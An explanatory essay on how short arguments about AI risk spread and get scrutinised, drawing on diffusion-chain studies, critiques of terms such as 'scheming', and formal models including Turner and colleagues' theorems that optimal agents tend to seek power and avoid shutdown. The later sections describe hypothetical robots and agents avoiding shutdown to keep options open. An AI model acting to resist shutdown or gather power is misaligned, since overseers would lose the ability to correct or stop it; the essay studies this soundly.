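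## How short arguments spread and escape scrutiny

Careful rewordings like these are also hard to pass on, because people drop details when they repeat what they have heard. Psychologists study this by giving a message to one person, who tells a second, who tells a third, and so on.

### What people keep when they pass a message on

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with different views of triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, then discussed it freely with the second person. The second person talked to the third, and so on. Everyone rated the danger afterwards. Nobody knew anything about triclosan beforehand, so the researchers used people's general worry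 about chemicals in food and cosmetics as their starting opinion.

The researchers traced 61 separate pieces of information through the conversations. In a typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 of them, 13 reached the next conversation, and three reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces along the way, and two of these were among the five left at the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two steps and then settled at about one piece in five per step. The chains also became less alike. At the start, 53% of what one chain's message contained was typically missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. One chain ended up focusing on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

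The judgement of danger survived retelling better than the facts behind it. In the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the negative statements remained at the tenth position, but only 11% of the positive ones. Listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of the message by a little under half a point for each point of difference. They then adjusted the message towards their own opinion before passing it on. Worried people tended to drop the reassuring statements and relaxed people the alarming ones, although this link was weak (a correlation of 0.25).

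Opinions within each chain varied too much to show where this process leads, so Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated it. In the simulation, a listener's opinion changes according to

new opinion = old opinion + *s* × (share of negative statements − old opinion),

where *s* measures how easily people are influenced. If *s* is 0.5, a listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.6. The listener then alters the message at random, with a bias towards that new opinion. When everyone in the chain started with the same leaning, the message drifted until it matched that leaning, sometimes even if it had originally supported the opposite view. After 50 retellings, most messages were either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring. A neutral message among neutral people could go either way by chance.

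If discussions of AI work like this, groups will retell a balanced account to fit their own view, as a warning if they are worried or as reassurance if they are relaxed. Each group will then hear its own opinion and may mistake it for independent support. Some arguments about AI have certainly lost details in retelling, such as Good's condition that the machine be docile.

But the triclosan study can't show how much of this happens among experts. Its participants were new to the subject, heard about it from one person and couldn't look anything up, whereas a researcher can reread Bostrom and argue with several colleagues.

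In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested two of these differences. They asked 154 people to write messages about nuclear energy or food additives, each to the next person in a chain, starting from articles that gave both sides. Messages about nuclear energy, which people dreaded more, became more negative along the chain, while the change for food additives was not statistically significant. People who knew more beforehand changed their opinions less. Even the best-informed third, who rated their knowledge between 39 and 71 out of 100, were mostly not experts. A rating of 40 to 60 meant having read more than five articles or one book.

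Each chain also split in two at the sixth person, with one person reading only the latest message and the other reading the original articles as well. Those who read the articles distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% for those who didn't. But reading the articles did not make their messages about nuclear energy significantly less negative. With only seven nuclear chains, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that people who check an original source will also correct the impression they formed from retellings.

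### Premises hidden in names

A premise can be hard to notice when it is part of a word's meaning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names that described what a piece of a program was supposed to achieve. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "understand" has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

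The word "reward" can mislead in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a reward is only a score that shapes a model's behaviour, whether or not the model knows about the score or wants it to be high. But in ordinary English a reward is something its recipient wants, so "the agent maximizes reward" sounds like a description of a desire, and it seems natural to conclude that the agent would seize control of its own scoring.

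Replacing the word makes the missing premise easier to see. "Training strengthened the behaviour that earned high scores, so the model will try to take control of the scores" follows only if the model has learned to represent the scores and plan to raise them. That may be true of some models, but somebody has to show it. "Goal" can blur the difference between what developers train a model to do and what the model plans towards. "Power-seeking" suggests ambition, although "power" has a narrower technical meaning in the theorems on instrumental convergence. Reassuring words can hide assumptions too, as when calling an AI system a "tool" assumes that it has no goals of its own.

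Some alignment researchers reply that people in the field already discount what these names suggest, just as statisticians understand "expectation" to mean a weighted average. Long replacement phrases are also hard to keep in mind, so they can make reasoning worse. These researchers would rather ask for a concrete example and check whether the argument works for it. They add that the more careful arguments do not depend on the word "reward". If a model learns to pursue whatever training reinforced, and taking control would get it more of that, there is a reason to worry no matter what people call it. This is a good reply, because a premise that uses a loaded word needs checking but may still be true.

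There is little evidence about how well researchers discount the names. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined hundreds of thousands of papers and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They describe attributing human traits to technology as automatic, even among technical experts. But growing use of a word doesn't show that it misleads the people who use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kambhampati and colleagues' stronger claim that phrases such as "the model's reasoning" have led experts to overestimate AI systems and pursue questionable research. McDermott thought that most AI researchers knew the pitfalls and did good work despite them.

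"Scheming" is a more recent example. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that the word can include at least four claims: that an AI system has goals its developers would not want, that it pursues them without instruction, that it hides this, and that it knows people can train it and tries to influence the process. Readers can easily take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all four.

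Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had raised the apes saw sentences in their signing. Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of a chimp named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues mean the comparison as a warning about method, and say they want better experiments because they take the risk from AI seriously.

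### Who goes looking for arguments

Even readers who notice every loaded word see only the arguments that someone has developed. People who find the case for AI risk convincing may spend years working on it, while people who find it silly mostly work on something else. Over time, the first group develops polished arguments and prepared answers, and the second has to improvise. A newcomer will probably find the first group more impressive, whether or not it is right.

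Suppose that each person who spends a year looking for a persuasive argument for some claim has a 30% chance of finding one if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The table shows how likely a reader who initially gave the claim a 10% chance should think it is after learning that at least one persuasive argument exists. It assumes that the searches are independent.

| Number of searches | Chance of at least one argument if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
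|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 96% | 1.04 | 10% |

After 30 searches, somebody will almost certainly have found a persuasive argument even if the claim is false, so the argument's existence is almost no evidence that the claim is true. Failed searches would be informative, but people rarely publish them. A reader who learned that exactly one of ten searches had succeeded should lower their estimate of the probability that the claim is true to about 3%, because a true claim would usually have produced more successes.

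The same calculation works for objections. Suppose a search for a good objection succeeds 10% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The initial 10% estimate that the claim is true should rise only to about 12.5% if one person has searched and found nothing, but to about 58% if ten people have. So the absence of good objections is strong evidence only if enough people have looked hard for them.

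Bad objections to an argument are not much evidence that it is right, either. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, in IEEE Spectrum, criticizes some well-known AI researchers for using arguments that "hardly merit refutation". But people who spend little time on a question tend to argue poorly about it even when their conclusion is right.

A long search for arguments tends to turn up ones that sound convincing. This is a problem for short verbal arguments, because readers have to judge them partly by how convincing they sound. If readers can check an argument completely, as they can with a proof, it doesn't matter how many people were looking for it.

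### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that few people had looked hard for objections to the classic arguments about AI risk. He explained why in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that had itself encouraged people to work on AI. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. By then, the arguments had helped to motivate millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. Yet apart from the work of Bostrom and the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky, there was very little writing on how an AI accident could cause an existential catastrophe, and hardly any sceptical experts had written down point by point where they disagreed.

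Garfinkel also criticized many of the arguments for using vague concepts, such as "optimisation power" and "general intelligence", and toy thought experiments that he did not consider strong evidence. Some of the thought experiments assumed that machines would struggle to learn human preferences because people can't state them precisely. But developers have trained systems to recognize faces, even though nobody can state precisely what a face looks like. This answers only part of the worry, since a machine could understand what people want without acting on it.

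He also criticised the inference from "most possible designs have this property" to "the design people build will probably have it". If an aeroplane has ten windows that can each be open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible arrangements leave at least one open. We still don't expect to find an open window on a plane, because engineers don't choose the arrangement at random. The claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power has a similar weakness if it relies on counting possible goals, because developers don't pick goals at random either. Estimating how much their methods favour safe goals requires evidence about training, which a count of possible goals doesn't provide.

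In a written question session after the interview, Garfinkel explained why he expected developers to notice bad goals early. A system's goals and abilities usually develop together during training. If developers trained a cleaning robot only to minimize dust, they would see it behave absurdly long before it could take over the world, and probably before it could open a door. The argument is less reassuring for a system that behaves well during training for the wrong reasons, though Garfinkel doubted that developers would miss that problem either. He still regarded AI safety as a high priority and wanted the field to grow.

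According to one long reply, several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized do not appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. A spoken interview also makes it hard to qualify claims precisely or point to the passages being criticized. This second point is weaker than the first, because Garfinkel had put some of his criticism in slides and a draft paper. The first point is a fair defence of the book. But if people gave money or changed careers because of arguments the book doesn't contain, a retelling persuaded them, as we would expect from the triclosan chains.

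Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these discussions, objected that the community had noticed many of the flaws. He was pessimistic about AI for reasons that the classic arguments mostly didn't capture. Garfinkel agreed that good critiques existed, citing ones that Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had written more than a decade earlier. He also mentioned Paul Christiano's influential 2018 post arguing against a very fast takeoff, and saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

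Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", but was not sure what. He remembered a time when many people around him thought the danger was very high and every existing criticism was weak. Another participant said this mostly did not match his experience, but a third, Rohin Shah, said it matched his. These are a few people's recollections, and Garfinkel warned that his might be exaggerated. More written criticism has appeared since then. For example, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is a philosophical analysis of popular sceptical arguments.

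### New arguments for the same priority

People who believe a conclusion because of an argument should become less confident in it when they give up one of the premises, unless they have found another reason to believe it. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes a case where people gave up a premise but still treated AI risk as a priority. *Superintelligence* assumed that AI capabilities would probably jump suddenly. This assumption supported the claim that one system could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. It also supported the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and fail, and developers would learn from those failures.

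By 2019, several prominent arguments did not depend on a sudden jump in AI progress. Christiano and Grace argued that even gradual progress could leave human values with little influence over the future if nobody solved the alignment problem first. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the one in *Superintelligence*, yet their supporters treated AI as a priority.

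A suspicious reader will conclude that people made AI risk a priority first and then found arguments to fit. The arguments' lack of detail gives this reading some support, since people usually examine an argument less closely when they already accept its conclusion.

On the other reading, people had several reasons from the start. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo counted at least six serious arguments among people at a single conference, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. A commenter on Adamczewski's post suggested that some people were already worried about misuse in 2010, but that the community only came to include them later. Another pointed out that a sudden jump can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. For example, if someone thinks a jump would lead to catastrophe half the time, and lowers their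 estimate of the chance of a jump from 20% to 5%, the risk from this source falls from 10% to 2.5%. Many people would still consider that a good reason to work on the problem.

The two readings differ on what should have happened to people's confidence. In this example the priority stays the same, but the estimate falls by three quarters. Garfinkel reported that many people, including him, had become more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years, which suggests that at least some of them were responding to reasons. To settle the matter, we would need a record of the probabilities the same people gave before and after, and the reasons they gave at the time.

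### Who knows the arguments and who believes them

Surveys give a rough idea of how much belief depends on knowing the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% said they knew it fairly well or well. (The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" the idea, which is a different and more striking finding.) Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many of them must have reached that conclusion without knowing the argument well, at least under that name. They may have come across the chess robot or coffee robot examples without the term, or picked up the idea from films.

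Experts who knew the safety literature were less likely to accept the common dismissals of AI risk. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that people can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, and some of the respondents worked on it professionally. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

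Field also gave the experts a short passage to read. Some got a warning by Russell, some got one of two other warnings, and the rest got an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence that experts aren't easily swayed by a short argument. However, many may have heard similar arguments before, and only 87 people got past this stage. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

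The research group AI Impacts published ten arguments for existential risk from AI, each in a few numbered steps with brief counterarguments, and invited readers of an online forum to vote on which were compelling. One argument is that humans dominate other species through superior abilities, so a more capable AI "species" would dominate humans. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Both are short enough to repeat in conversation and contain little about how AI systems work.

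Commenters found the appeal to expert opinion the least compelling of the ten arguments. One said that AI experts had mostly dismissed the possibility of human-level AI, and that their forecasts moved by 20 years when the wording of a question changed slightly. Another thought the counterarguments were poor and offered better ones, some of which seemed stronger than the arguments for risk. But this reader found it hard to judge while "embedded in a community that's devoted to promoting the arguments in favor". The commenters were forum users who chose to take part, so their opinions can't substitute for a survey of experts.

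Another commenter wanted to vote in odds instead. One of the people behind the poll replied that asking for a likelihood ratio for each argument wouldn't work well, because the arguments are not independent. Several of the ten describe the same route to catastrophe using different concepts, so a reader who multiplied all ten ratios would count some of the same evidence more than once. If each ratio were 2, multiplying them would raise the reader's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 99%, which would be justified only if the arguments were independent.

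## What a formal model does to a verbal argument: three cases from other sciences

A vote like the one AI Impacts held can show which arguments people find compelling, but not whether the conclusions follow from the premises. Researchers can check that by formalizing the arguments, as they did with Russell's coffee robot. Other sciences have long done this, and some of their cases are old enough that we can see how they turned out.

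Evolutionary biologists rely on formal models because evolution is usually too slow for experiments and plausible stories about it are easy to invent. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) describes how a modeller works out what follows from the assumptions of a verbal hypothesis and compares the result with what the hypothesis predicted. If the two differ, the modeller has shown, without collecting data, that the hypothesis is wrong in that form.

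One example is about altruism. Animals that stay near their birthplace have many relatives as neighbours, so biologists long assumed that staying put would by itself help indiscriminate altruism evolve. In 1992 Taylor used a simple model to show that it would not, because relatives who live close together also compete with each other, and in the model this competition exactly cancelled the benefit of helping. Altruism needed some further condition to evolve, for example about whether animals move away before or after they breed.

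Taylor's model can't establish when real animals move away, because a model tests only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Checking whether the premises are true requires observation. Servedio and colleagues warn that a model that changes an assumption central to the verbal hypothesis tests a different hypothesis. They also warn that a model may show that something can happen under certain conditions without showing how common those conditions are.

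### The handicap principle

A peacock's long tail makes him easier for predators to see and catch. In *Mate Selection*, the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi (1975) proposed that peahens prefer long tails for this reason. The tail is a test, and a male who survives with one has shown that he is strong. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later applied it to animal signals of every kind. In its short form, the principle is that signals are reliable because they handicap the animals that send them. Zahavi was more cautious in the 1975 paper, where he wrote that his examples were not proof and that other hypotheses might explain them.

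There is little in the argument about the peahen's offspring. In an invented example, half of young males are strong and half are weak, whatever their tail length. Among short-tailed males, 90% of the strong and 60% of the weak survive to breed. Among long-tailed males, 60% of the strong and 20% of the weak survive. Strong males then make up 60% of the short-tailed survivors and 75% of the long-tailed ones, so a peahen who chooses a long-tailed mate is more likely to get a strong one.

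But if sons inherit both their father's strength and his tail, only 50% of the sons of long-tailed males survive, compared with 78% of the sons of short-tailed males. Daughters who inherit the strength without the tail survive more often than the daughters of short-tailed males, but by less than five percentage points. So a peahen that chooses a long-tailed male gets a better mate but has fewer surviving offspring.

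The biologist John Maynard Smith raised this objection and recognized that verbal arguments couldn't settle it. Penn and Számadó (2019) report in *The Handicap Principle* that three models from the 1970s tested Zahavi's proposal and none supported it. In Maynard Smith's model, the proposal failed even though daughters escaped the handicap. R. A. Fisher had explained decades earlier how a long tail can spread even if it reveals nothing about a male's quality. If most females already prefer long tails, sons with long tails find more mates.

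In 1977 Zahavi suggested something different: that males adjust their displays to their own condition, and that a given display costs a weak male more than a strong one. Alan Grafen turned a version of this into mathematics. In Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990), each male has a quality that females can't see, and he chooses how much to advertise. Females use the advertising to estimate his quality. Grafen looked for a rule for males and a rule for females such that nobody could do better by switching to another rule. He showed that an honest pair of rules exists if

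(cost of advertising slightly more) ÷ (benefit of seeming slightly better)

is smaller for better males. The table shows why this ratio matters, using invented numbers and only two kinds of male. A male grows a long tail if the benefit to him is greater than the cost.

| Cost to strong males | Cost to weak males | Benefit to strong males | Benefit to weak males | Who grows a long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
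| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Both, so it reveals nothing |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | Only strong males |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Only strong males |
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 5 | Only strong males, who pay nothing |

In the top row the tail is costly but gives females no information. In the bottom row it is an honest signal, even though it has no cost for the males who grow it. An honest signal must have a lower cost or a greater benefit for better signallers, but the cost they actually bear doesn't matter. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating. A weak male in the bottom row avoids the cost of 7 by not cheating.

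Grafen nevertheless wrote that the model had "vindicated" Zahavi's major claims, and that males signal in this way because doing so is costly. Leading biologists agreed. Maynard Smith apologized to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society, and Richard Dawkins, who had mocked the idea, changed his mind. The handicap principle became the standard explanation of honest signals.

Penn and Számadó argue that this was a mistake. In their view, Grafen's model supports Zahavi's 1977 suggestion that males signal despite the cost, and only as much as is worthwhile. The claim that honest signals must be costly came from an extra assumption, that signalling has no cost for the worst males, so any male that advertises more must bear some cost. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and derives the full range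 of stable solutions. In some, honest signals cost nothing, and in others, producing the signal benefits the signaller even before anyone responds.

This is partly a dispute about a name. Grafen thought that Zahavi had mainly meant the version in the model, and little harm would have followed if biologists had used "handicap principle" only for that version. But they kept using it for the old claim as well. Because they believed it had been proved mathematically that honest signals are costly, many of them spent years measuring how costly signals were. Very few tested whether signals cost less for better signallers, as Grafen's model required.

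Grafen's proof showed that honest signalling could be stable, but not how likely it was to evolve. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a standard signalling game in which both handicap signalling and partly honest signalling were possible, and found that partly honest signalling was much more likely to evolve.

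### Setting fire to the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the air. The argument was short. The explosion would be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei react with each other, the reactions would release heat, and the heat would cause more reactions until the fire had spread around the world. As in Good's intelligence explosion, each step causes the next. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take the chance.

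At Los Alamos, Edward Teller asked Emil Konopinski to work out whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, that Konopinski had shown such a fire to be "incredibly impossible". Further calculations supported his conclusion, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the work in 1946.

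They compared how fast the heated air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei collide, how likely a collision is to cause a reaction, and how much energy each reaction releases. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as radiation. This radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature.

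Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately chose assumptions that overstated the danger. They gave each nucleus a target area of two barns, the unit physicists use for such areas, and assumed that every hit caused a reaction. In experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen, the corresponding figure had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed a high value for the energy each reaction released and allowed for the electrons staying cooler than the nuclei, which would reduce the energy loss. They considered, too, whether steam from a heated ocean would add enough hydrogen to the air to make a difference.

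Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. But the margin narrowed as the temperature rose, which the physicists called disquieting. At around a hundred billion degrees, the loss was at most a few times the gain. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. If a much larger bomb did, the radiation would take still more energy from the electrons on its way out, and this would stop the reaction.

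Exaggerated values let the physicists reach a conclusion without waiting for measurements. This works only when the answer is the same for every value that might be correct. If the gain had exceeded the loss with those values, they would have learned only that somebody needed to measure the reaction rate before testing a bomb.

A calculation like this also covers only the processes that someone thought to include, and the three physicists acknowledged this. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but left open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. They noted that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called further work highly desirable. Bethe left out these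 reservations when he called the event "incredibly impossible", although his conclusion was correct.

The calculation did not entirely remove the fear. James Conant, who helped run the project, was so stunned by the length and brightness of the flash at the first test that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The big push

In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined a poor country that moves 20,000 unemployed workers from the land into a new shoe factory. The factory would probably lose money if it were the only one. But if many industries built factories at the same time, their workers would earn more and buy each other's products, and all the factories might make a profit. A country could therefore stay poor because no single firm had a reason to build first, and a coordinated programme of investment, a "big push", could lift it out of poverty.

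This idea and others like it were very influential for about 15 years, and then economists stopped discussing them. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Krugman attributes this to method, not to evidence against the ideas. The big push depends on economies of scale, meaning that a factory's cost per item falls as it produces more. Economies of scale tend to produce firms large enough to influence prices, but economists at the time could model a whole economy only by assuming that every firm took prices as given. As the profession came to expect models, an argument without one seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless". Some of the theory's supporters made things worse by rejecting mathematical models on principle.

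Economists also had a short objection that seemed good. If modern factories are more productive, firms will build them without a push.

Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny finally produced a model in 1989. In Krugman's simplified version, the economy makes many goods, and *x* workers are available for each good. With traditional methods, each worker makes one item. A factory needs *F* workers before it can make anything, then *c* more for each item, where *c* is less than 1. To attract workers, it has to pay *w* times the traditional wage. It can't charge more than traditional producers do, so an item's price equals one traditional wage.

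A factory that opens alone sells as many items as traditional producers sold before, which is *x*. It makes a profit if

*w*(*F* + *cx*) < *x*.

If every industry opens a factory at once, each employs all *x* of its workers and makes (*x* − *F*)/*c* items. People can afford to buy them all because incomes have risen too. Each factory then makes a profit if

*wx* < (*x* − *F*)/*c*.

In an example with 100 workers per good, *F* = 20 and *c* = 0.5, factories pay 50% above the traditional wage. A factory that opens alone needs 70 workers, pays them 105 and earns 100, so no firm wants to go first. If all the factories open together, each pays 150 in wages and earns 160, so they all make a profit.

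With these numbers, the trap exists only if the wage premium is between about 43% and 60%. Below that range, a single factory can make a profit, so the economy industrializes without help. Above it, factories lose money even if they all open together.

The result therefore depends on the wage premium. If factories pay the traditional wage, so that *w* is 1, both conditions reduce to *F* + *cx* < *x*. Any factory that would be profitable alongside the others would then also be profitable alone, as the objection says. The abstract of Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's *Industrialization and the Big Push* describes the requirement more generally, saying that a factory has to help other industries in some way other than through its profits. A factory that is losing money has no profits to spend on other industries' goods, but it can still help them by paying high wages, which its workers spend, or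 by sharing the cost of a railway.

Krugman observes that verbal accounts had made it seem that the big push must be true, whereas the model showed that it might be. The model doesn't establish whether any particular country is caught in such a trap. But it shows that economists need to find out how much more factories have to pay and how large the factories need to be, which nobody could have learned from the sentence about firms waiting for each other.

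This model came 46 years after Rosenstein-Rodan's paper. Krugman's account of it takes only three pages, two equations and a diagram, and he wonders whether somebody could have written it in 1955. He compares the delay with the history of European maps of Africa. Early maps showed Timbuktu and the River Niger based on travellers' tales. When mapmakers began to insist on reliable measurements, they drew the coast much more accurately but left the interior blank. The demand for models also affected which ideas economists kept. They wrote a great many papers about Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labour because they had the tools to model it, though Krugman considers it less interesting and poorly supported.

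How much economists lost is uncertain. Stiglitz (1993) replied to Krugman that ideas of this kind had remained a major subject of research and a standard part of graduate teaching, and that Nicholas Kaldor and James Mirrlees had published a formal growth model in the 1960s that included some of them. Krugman still thinks economists are basically right to insist on models, and doubts that better theory would have greatly improved policy. The stricter mapmakers also removed some false reports, including one of a region whose inhabitants had mouths in their stomachs.

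Still, economists who dismissed the big push because it lacked a model were mistaken. The lack of a model meant that nobody had checked the argument, and in this case it was also due to the limits of their tools. People who ignore an argument about AI until somebody has formalized it could make the same mistake, and they may have less than 46 years to correct it.

### What the short versions left out

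In all three cases the conclusion depended on comparing two quantities, and the short argument included only one. Zahavi's principle covers how much a signal handicaps an honest male, but not how much it would handicap a cheat. The argument about the atmosphere includes the heat that reactions release but omits the heat that escapes. The objection to the big push accounts for how productive factories are, but not for the higher wages they have to pay. Once somebody had written the model, the missing quantity was hard to overlook, because the equations couldn't be solved without it.

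Formalization seems to do this often, but we can't estimate from these three cases how often it overturns a verbal argument. They are well known partly because the models changed people's minds or started a dispute. A model that confirms what everyone already believed attracts much less attention. To estimate the rate, someone would have to choose a set of verbal arguments without knowing how they would fare, such as every untested hypothesis in one journal in one year, then formalize them and count how many held up.

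## Instrumental convergence written as mathematics

Since 2019, researchers have produced several mathematical versions of the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power. Most of their proofs use a count of possible goals to show that more of them favour keeping options open than closing them off. People disagree more about whether such a count can predict what trained agents will do than about the proofs themselves.

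### Power as the ability to pursue many goals

Some researchers had predicted that intelligent agents would seek power, and others had replied that this was anthropomorphism. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the question with a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning. It has four parts:

- a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in;
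- a set of actions, each of which takes the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance;
- a reward function, which gives every state a number;
- a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much the agent cares about the future.

A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full value. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and about 0.35 ten steps from now, and an agent that collects 1 at every step forever gets a total of 10. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total. Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

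They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a given state, they took the best total the agent could earn from there under one reward function, then averaged this over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't change that. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, which keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

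Suppose a robot has two actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a junction, where it picks one of three outcomes and stays in it. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. A robot that has shut down collects the same reward forever, which averages 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total averages 5. Subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a power of 0.5. At the junction the robot can take the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75, so its power there is 0.75.

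Now suppose the robot is patient enough that the single step at the junction makes no difference. It will head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, and three of them lie beyond the junction, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. This is true as long as all four rewards come from the same continuous distribution. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

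Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing a distribution, so they counted rearrangements. Suppose the four final states, including shutdown, have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and another state has it in the remaining 18.

Their theorem generalizes this. Suppose the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one, and suppose the agent has no other way to reach those states. Then, for any reward function and any discount rate, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. A related theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. They tend not to end up in any one particular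 state that they could stay in forever, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who survives can go on to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

This isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues also built a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the better choice only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions. They also noted that their measure can overstate what a real agent can do. Some lottery ticket wins, so an agent that always made the best choice would have the power to win the lottery. They offered a second version of the measure, based on the best policy the agent knows about.

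The theorems cover less than the short argument does. Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, and they warned that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the state, and that most trained agents don't act optimally. They conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also wrote that nobody yet understood formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others.

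### What training does to the count

Suppose a laboratory trains many of these robots to accept shutdown, and 95% of them come to prefer it when asked. A robot picked at random then has a 5% chance of staying on. Someone who relied on the count would still expect 75% of the robots to stay on, because 18 of the 24 arrangements favour it. That estimate is wrong because the count gives every arrangement equal weight. After training, the six arrangements that favour shutdown account for 95% of the robots and the other 18 for 5%, so each of the six is on average 57 times as common as each of the 18.

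The 95% figure is invented, and training could have the opposite effect. If training gave higher scores to robots that stayed on longer, 99% of the robots might come to resist shutdown. The theorem is true in both cases, but the prediction comes from knowing what the training did.

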